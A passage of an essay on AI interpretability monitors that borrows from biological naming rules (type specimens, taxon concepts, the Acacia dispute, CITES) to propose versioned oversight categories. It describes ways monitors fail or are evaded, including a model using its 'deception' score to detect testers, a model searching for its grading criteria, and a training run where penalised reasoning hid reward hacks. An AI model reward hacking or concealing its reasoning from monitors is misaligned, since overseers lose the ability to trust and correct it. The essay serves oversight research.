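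Nalagatla and colleagues show that one method can handle both discovered and chosen categories in language models. To discover categories, they start with a word and find others with a similar pattern of positive and negative activation entries. The neighbours of "France" include Paris, Spain and Italy, and a clustering step separates the capital from the other countries. They also tested 175 categories that people chose, requiring each to be easier to detect than 100 random word sets of the same size. Nearly all passed in every model.

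Their discovered groups have AUCs of 0.986 or more, but the test measures whether the members of a group can be told apart from random words by the same kind of pattern that grouped them. A group could pass even if people could not say what it means. Before using a group for oversight, people would still have to define it and test it on texts that were not used to find it. This matters more as the number of candidates grows. If a developer tests 1,000 useless candidates, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass.

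Writing a definition can also remove part of what the method discovered. Suppose 70 of the 100 texts with the highest "strategic manipulation" values show a model manipulating someone, and 30 show it searching for hidden files. If people define the concept as manipulation, they will label those 30 as negative examples and train the probe to ignore them. They could write another definition for the searches, but only if they notice them. The probe also doesn't detect candidate concepts that nobody chose or anything the discovery method missed.

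### An alarm for what the list misses

Overseers could also keep the fixed list and raise an alarm when it accounts for unusually little of what the model is doing. They would not have to name a new danger in advance. They would learn only that something fell outside the list, then read the transcript to find out what.

A residual alarm would group unlike things together, as Linnaeus's class for leftovers did with ferns and fungi, though this comparison does not appear in the papers on residuals. An overseer also can't examine an unexplained activation directly, as a botanist can examine a fern, and has only more numbers to go on.

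The size of the residual is a weak signal. A short list always leaves out a great deal, including grammar and punctuation, so an alarm would have to compare the residual with its normal size for similar text. Even then, it could easily miss a small addition. If the residual normally has length 10 and a new plan adds a part of length 1 at right angles to it, the total length becomes √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. Normal variation would easily hide this rise of half a per cent, and an unfamiliar language or file format could cause a much larger one. The earlier SAE study of reinforcement learning is another reason for caution, because the unexplained variance hardly changed while the active features changed a lot.

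It may be better to check whether the unnamed part changes the model's answer. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) runs a model with and without its side channel and measures how often the answers agree. If 9,700 of 10,000 answers match, the score is 0.97. An overseer could treat each disagreement as a warning and read the other 300 cases, though the paper uses the score to assess a whole model, not to flag individual answers.

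The paper also gives a limit on the error. For n independent examples, the probability that the measured score is off by at least e is no more than

2 × exp(−2ne²)

With 10,000 examples and an error of 0.02, this is about 0.0007. The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same population as the test examples, and a danger that nobody foresaw may well come from a different one.

This check also misses influence that leaves the answer unchanged, such as when the side channel raises an answer's probability from 51 to 99 per cent. Because a language model chooses a new word at every step, removing the unnamed part could also cause many harmless changes, such as "big" instead of "large". Overseers would need to compare the meaning of whole answers rather than single words.

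Steerling has the parts needed for either kind of alarm, but Madsen and colleagues did not test its residual as one. Overseers would have to watch the unknown concepts as well as the residual, because training makes those concepts absorb whatever the named ones miss. The residual can therefore stay small when the named vocabulary fails. In the example with terms of 2, 7 and 1, an alarm on the residual would monitor 10 per cent of the total, while the named concepts leave out 80 per cent.

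Leakage could defeat even that broader alarm. If the "sports" score carries information about gender, that information is in the known part, so neither the unknown part nor the residual has to grow. If a model used small changes in its "deception" score to track whether it was facing a tester, the alarm would not go off, because the list would appear to account for everything.

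## How should the vocabulary be revised, and by whom?

An alarm for unlisted activity is only useful if overseers revise the list. They may add a category for what they found, divide an old one, or merge two that turned out to be the same. If Hull was right that theory and classification develop together, overseers will have to keep revising the list as they learn more about models. Each revision makes alarm counts harder to compare with those from earlier years, and it may remove a category that a regulator's rules refer to. Biologists have had similar trouble for more than 250 years, because customs officers, doctors and gardeners keep using the names while taxonomists change the groups.

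### How a name survives a change of group

A zoologist who names a new species designates a type specimen, usually one preserved animal in a museum, and the name belongs to that specimen permanently. The type doesn't have to be typical of the species. If a later author splits the species in two, the part that includes the type keeps the old name and the other part needs a different one. If a later author merges two species, the merged species includes two types, and taxonomists normally use the older name, a rule called priority. A genus also has a type, which is one of its species.

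Othniel Marsh named the dinosaur genera *Apatosaurus* in 1877 and *Brontosaurus* in 1879. In 1903 Elmer Riggs concluded that they were one genus, so *Apatosaurus*, the older name, applied to both. In 2015 Emanuel Tschopp and colleagues separated them again, and *Brontosaurus* came back into use. Each name was still tied to its type species, the species that fixes what a genus name refers to, so nobody had to invent a name or vote on one.

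International codes of nomenclature contain these rules. The zoological code alone has 90 articles and more than 600 subsections, according to Thomson, Pyle and colleagues (2018), in *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation*. They stress that the major codes deliberately leave taxonomists free to draw groups as they see fit, so the type specimen is the only link between naming and classifying. Van Wyk (2007), in *The end justifies the means*, points out that no code requires botanists to follow a particular approach to classification, and that users of classifications have always chosen for themselves.

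This freedom also protects bad work. The zoological code recommends, but does not require, that people who settle a disputed name support their decision with enough data. *Taxonomy and conservation of grassland earless dragons*, a 2019 revision of a group of Australian lizards, argues that zoologists therefore have to treat substandard work with more respect than it deserves.

### One name, several groups

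A type fixes where a name belongs but not how far the group extends. Franz (2005), in *On the lack of good scientific reasons for the growing phylogeny/classification gap*, illustrates this with an invented genus, *Fantasia*, that four authors revise in turn:

| Author | Extent of *F. prima* | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricius, 1798 | All the specimens | None |
| Champion, 1903 | Smaller, after losing specimens to two new species | *F. secunda* and *F. tertia* |
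| Bondar, 1948 | Larger again, with most of *F. secunda* added | *F. tertia* receives the rest of *F. secunda* |
| Afterall, 2000 | Larger than in 1798 or 1903, and overlapping with Bondar's version | *F. secunda* returns; *F. tertia* moves to a new genus |

All four authors followed the rules, and *F. prima* kept one name and one type for two centuries. But a museum drawer labelled *F. prima* could hold any of four groups, depending on which author the curator used.

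Some taxonomists therefore cite a name together with a source, as in "*F. prima* sec. Champion (1903)", where "sec." is short for the Latin *secundum*, "according to". They call a name combined with one author's meaning a taxon concept. In a real example from Franz, Keller redefined the ant tribe Ectatommini in 2000 and moved several genera, and none of these changes required a new name. A database that stores only names would show no difference between Keller's tribe and the one Lattke had described in 1994, but a database of taxon concepts can store both and compare them.

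Once each meaning has its own label, taxonomists can work out how any two are related. The groups they refer to may be identical, one may contain the other, they may partly overlap, or they may have nothing in common. Franz, Pier and colleagues (2016), in *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned*, compared the primates in two editions of *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard reference, in this way and found that nearly a third of the names were unreliable guides to meaning across the editions. Jansen and Franz (2015), in *Phylogenetic revision of Minyomerus Horn, 1876 sec. Jansen & Franz, 2015*, used 13 such comparisons to link 14 treatments of a group of weevils published between 1831 and 2015. The work is slow, but a biologist can use the result to tell whether a record from 1903 still counts as a record of the same species.

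### The fight over *Acacia*

Strict priority can force very many people to change the names they use, so the codes also allow exceptions. Botanists made their most bitterly disputed exception for *Acacia*, a genus of roughly 1,400 species of trees and shrubs. Evidence had accumulated that these species belonged to several genera. The type species of *Acacia* was *Acacia nilotica*, a thorn tree from Africa and Asia, so the name should have stayed with that tree and about 160 related species in Africa, Asia and the Americas. Nearly a thousand species, almost all Australian, would have been renamed *Racosperma*.

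In 2003 the botanists Anthony Orchard and Bruce Maslin proposed giving *Acacia* a new, Australian type, arguing that this would change far fewer names. Opponents replied that the thorn trees grow in many more countries, that people there also depend on the names, and that botanists should not drop priority just because one country has more species. Both sides wanted to minimise disruption, but they disagreed about how much weight to give the number of species renamed and how much to give the countries and people affected.

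A specialist committee backed the proposal. At the 2005 botanical congress in Vienna, about 55 per cent of the votes went against it, but overturning a committee's recommendation took 60 per cent, so the Australian trees kept the name. Many botanists considered this illegitimate, and the dispute lasted until the 2011 congress in Melbourne upheld the decision. The African species are now in *Vachellia* and *Senegalia*.

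In 2010, the commission that administers the zoological code refused a similar request to change the type species of the large genus *Drosophila* in advance. The type species is not the laboratory fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, so the laboratory fly may lose its famous name if taxonomists ever divide the genus.

### Should anyone govern the groups?

Garnett and Christidis (2017), in *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation*, wanted rules for how organisms are grouped as well as how the groups are named. They argued that international conservation agreements are written as if species were fixed, while taxonomists keep splitting and merging them without oversight. They feared that splitting would lead trophy hunters to target small populations and would draw money towards the groups that taxonomists split most. They proposed that the International Union of Biological Sciences set up a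 process to restrict "the freedom of taxonomic action", with subcommittees to check taxonomic papers for compliance.

More than 150 taxonomists signed the reply by Thomson and colleagues. They said that the boundaries of a species are a hypothesis, which researchers must be free to revise, and that Garnett and Christidis had offered no evidence for the harms they described. Money does not simply follow the number of species. Under the US Endangered Species Act, fishes are 11 per cent of the protected species but receive 61 per cent of government funding. An earlier study had found that taxonomic change had no consistent effect on conservation and that, if anything, splitting species tended to increase protection.

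Thomson and colleagues also argued that stability can do harm. If taxonomists leave a rare species lumped together with a common one, the rare species' population looks larger and safer than it is. A supervisory body would also be open to pressure from anyone with money or policy at stake in splitting a species. Thomson and colleagues would rather change the laws that protect species, so that they cite the description they rely on as well as the name. *Taxonomy is not beholden to its dependencies* (2017), another rebuttal, rejects the idea that taxonomy is a service to conservation.

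Garnett and Christidis (2018), in *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance*, answered that they wanted an agreed process for testing a new classification before users accept it, not a way to stop anyone from publishing. Lawyers had already petitioned the US government to impose one definition of species on the Endangered Species Act, so others would organise the process if taxonomists did not.

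Thomson and colleagues had the better evidence about harm, but their remedy is incomplete, because someone must choose a source before a law can cite it. The two sides later moved closer on this point. In a 2021 paper, Scott Thomson, the lead author of the reply, joined Conix and others in tracing duplicated effort, conflicts of interest and confusion to the lack of a well-governed list of the world's species. *Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system*, a 2023 survey of taxonomists and users of taxonomy, found broad agreement on the need for such a list and on how to govern it.

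### How CITES keeps the law still

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) restricts trade in the species listed in its three appendices. A customs officer needs to know what a name on a permit covers, even if taxonomists have recently revised the classification. *Resolution Conf. 12.11 (Rev. CoP19)* recognizes that names keep changing and has the member countries adopt standard references for them. A new classification has no effect on the treaty until the members adopt it.

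CITES also has rules for when taxonomists revise a classification. If they split a species in Appendix I or II, the new species stays in the same appendix as its parent, under its new name, and a species that moves to another genus keeps its listing, as CITES explains in a document for its standing committee. In the same document, CITES describes the rule for Appendix III, to which individual countries can add species, as unclear. An older version of the resolution, CITES's *Résolution Conf. 12.11 (Rev. CoP16)*, has the secretariat and a scientific committee determine whether a proposed name change would alter the scope of protection, so that a change of scope doesn't pass as a change of wording.

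Fixed references go out of date. Garnett and Christidis noted that one of the CITES references for birds was from 1975, and that the Red List of threatened species followed different references for the same groups. The European Commission's *Commission regulation (EC) No 865/2006* (2006) required officials to use the 1993 edition of *Mammal Species of the World* on permits, although a new edition had come out in 2005, and the EU did not switch to it until 2012. References also multiply, and CITES's *CoP17 Doc. 81.1* reports that it had become difficult to tell which publication applied to groups such as whales and primates. For plants, *Consensus classifications are crucial for conservation* recommends agreed checklists from international networks of botanists. Some of these networks already supply checklists to CITES.

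### Names defined by the tree

The PhyloCode, a rival set of naming rules that took effect in 2020, does fix the extent of a group. Its users define a name by a branch of the evolutionary tree (an ancestor and all its descendants), such as "the smallest branch that contains both species A and species B". Anyone who accepts a particular tree can work out exactly which species the name covers. Names also don't depend on rank, whereas under the zoological code a taxonomist who turns a family into a subfamily has to change the ending of its name from -idae to -inae, even if its members stay the same.

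Critics object that a group's membership can change drastically when the tree does. One common definition of the dinosaurs, older than the PhyloCode but of the same kind, was the smallest branch containing *Triceratops* and the house sparrow. In 2017 Matthew Baron and colleagues proposed a new tree on which *Triceratops* was more closely related to birds than to *Diplodocus*. The definition would then have excluded *Diplodocus*, one of the best-known dinosaurs, so they rewrote the definition to include it by name. Franz has a different objection, that redefining names to respond less to new findings would leave systematists without proper names to communicate what they had learned. Taxon concepts, by contrast, leave the old names alone and record each new meaning beside them.

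### What a monitor could borrow

None of these taxonomists was writing about AI, but monitors need some of the same things.

The closest equivalent to a type specimen would be a stored set of reference examples for each category, since one example would rarely be enough. The examples would have to be texts, not activations, so that overseers could run them through any model. A new model given a text in which an older model lied is only reading the lie, so overseers should also store the situation that led to the lie and see what the new model does in it.

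If a category splits, its name would stay with the part that includes the reference examples. Suppose Anthropic had chosen the transcript in which Mythos Preview searched for its grading criteria as the reference example of "strategic manipulation", and later separated manipulating people from searching for hidden information. The name would stay with the searches. Zoologists accept such mismatches. The fossil whale *Basilosaurus* kept its name, which means "king lizard", after Richard Owen showed that it was a mammal. But reviewers of transcripts read a label as a description, so a misleading one would do more damage. Overseers could give each category a permanent code, such as C17, and revise the description separately. Otherwise they would need exceptions like the one for *Acacia*, and someone with the authority to grant them.

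A probe that developers rebuild from the same stored examples for each new model is more like a PhyloCode name. The examples and the recipe stay fixed, but the new model's activations determine which cases count as deception. An important case can fall on the wrong side of the boundary, as *Diplodocus* did, and overseers will notice only if they check that specific case.

The counterpart of a taxon concept is a versioned definition, such as "deception, version 2", that includes a written description, examples, the probe or feature, the layer and the threshold. The threshold has to be included because earlier tests of updated models showed that the same threshold can produce many more false alarms after an update. A conversion table would then show how the categories in one version relate to those in the next, as taxonomic alignments do for primates and weevils.

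| In biology | For a monitor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type specimen | Reference examples that determine which part of a divided category keeps the name | Researchers store labelled examples; using them to settle names is a proposal |
| Taxon concept | Definition, examples, detector and threshold under one version number | Proposal |
| Alignment of two classifications | Conversion table between versions | Proposal |
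| CITES standard reference | Safety rule that cites one version until a fixed date | Proposal |
| No close counterpart | Retesting the detector after each model update | Done in research; proposed here as routine |

Text filters provide a partial precedent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a model that classifies text according to a written policy. OpenAI tested it on examples released with a 2022 paper and adapted one policy to allow for later changes. Old examples can therefore remain useful after a definition changes, but someone has to check whether the old labels still fit. If a 2022 annotator marked a text as harmless and the new policy forbids it, the test would count a correct flag as an error.

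### A fall in alarms with no change in the model

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 transcripts a month and raises 500 alarms for "deception". The overseers decide that the category is too broad, so in version 2 they limit "deception" to false statements and add a category called "withholding" for cases in which the model leaves out something important. On the same transcripts, version 2 raises 300 alarms for deception and 200 for withholding.

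A chart of deception alarms would show a 40 per cent fall, even though the transcripts, and so the model's behaviour, are the same. With a conversion table, the overseers can add the 300 and the 200 to recover the original 500.

The next month they install a new model, and version 2 raises 330 alarms for deception and 270 for withholding. Version 1 would have counted all 600 as deception, an increase of 20 per cent on the original 500. Comparing only the 330 deception alarms with the original 500 makes this look like an improvement of about a third.

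This addition works only if version 2 divided the old category cleanly, which the totals alone can't show. The same totals could also arise like this:

| | Deception, version 2 | Withholding, version 2 | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, version 1 | 280 | 190 | 30 | 500 |
| No alarm in version 1 | 20 | 10 | 99,470 | 99,500 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Here version 2 drops 30 of the old cases and adds 30 that version 1 had missed. The old category and the two new ones overlap, like Bondar's and Afterall's versions of *F. prima*, so the overseers can't recover the old category by adding the two new ones. They have to run both versions on the same transcripts and compare them case by case to find this out. They should also read the 30 dropped cases, because nobody will review them from now on.

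### Who should decide

If a model's release depends on the number of deception alarms, its developer has a reason to define deception narrowly. *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (2020) addresses the same concern for species lists. Its first principle is that decisions about the list must be independent of political and economic considerations, and that whoever pays for the list must not interfere with its content.

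The rest of that principle, a warning that a list optimised for conservation may lack legitimacy for other purposes, applies less well to oversight vocabularies. Many taxonomists objected to serving conservation at all, but an oversight vocabulary exists to serve overseers. The people who rely on it should therefore have a say in its categories, as Van Wyk wanted for the users of plant names.

CITES suggests a way to divide the work. Interpretability researchers could still propose and publish new categories at any time. A safety rule, such as a limit on the rate of deception alarms before release, would use one version of the vocabulary until a fixed date. People outside the team that built the model would decide whether a revision changes what the rule covers. Until they decided otherwise, a category split off from an old one would stay under the same rules, so the 200 withholding cases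 would still count towards the limit on deception. The date matters because monitoring can't go as long without an update as European customs officers did without a new list of mammals. If overseers found a new danger, they could add a category for it immediately without changing the old ones, and leave narrowing or merging definitions until the scheduled revision.

### When training changes what a category means

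All of this assumes that the model stays the same while people revise the categories, but developers may also train the model against a category. The nearest biological case is barnyard grass in rice fields. Generations of farmers pulled up every weed they could recognise, which favoured barnyard grass that looked like rice. Because farmers used appearance to decide which plants to pull, it became a less reliable sign of which plants were rice.

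Developers can do this to a model much faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

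Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the start and the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, to 1,260. A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have found 888 at first and about 801 at the end. Its count would have fallen by 10 per cent even though hacking had increased, and the number of hacks it missed would have risen from 112 to about 459.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode involved text, not activations, and one small run can't show how often the same thing would happen to a probe or an SAE feature. It could happen to either, though, if developers rewarded a model for keeping a "deception" score low.

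Versioned definitions would not reveal such a change, because the definition, detector and threshold all stay the same. Stored transcripts might not reveal it either. A monitor for talk of hacking would still flag every old transcript in which the model discussed its hacks, so it would pass the test while missing a third of the new hacks. Google could detect the problem because the solutions themselves also contained a sign of hacking. Overseers need a similar measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the monitor, and fresh examples from the model after each round of training. They could also keep a second detector out of training and give control of it to people who don't set the model's rewards.
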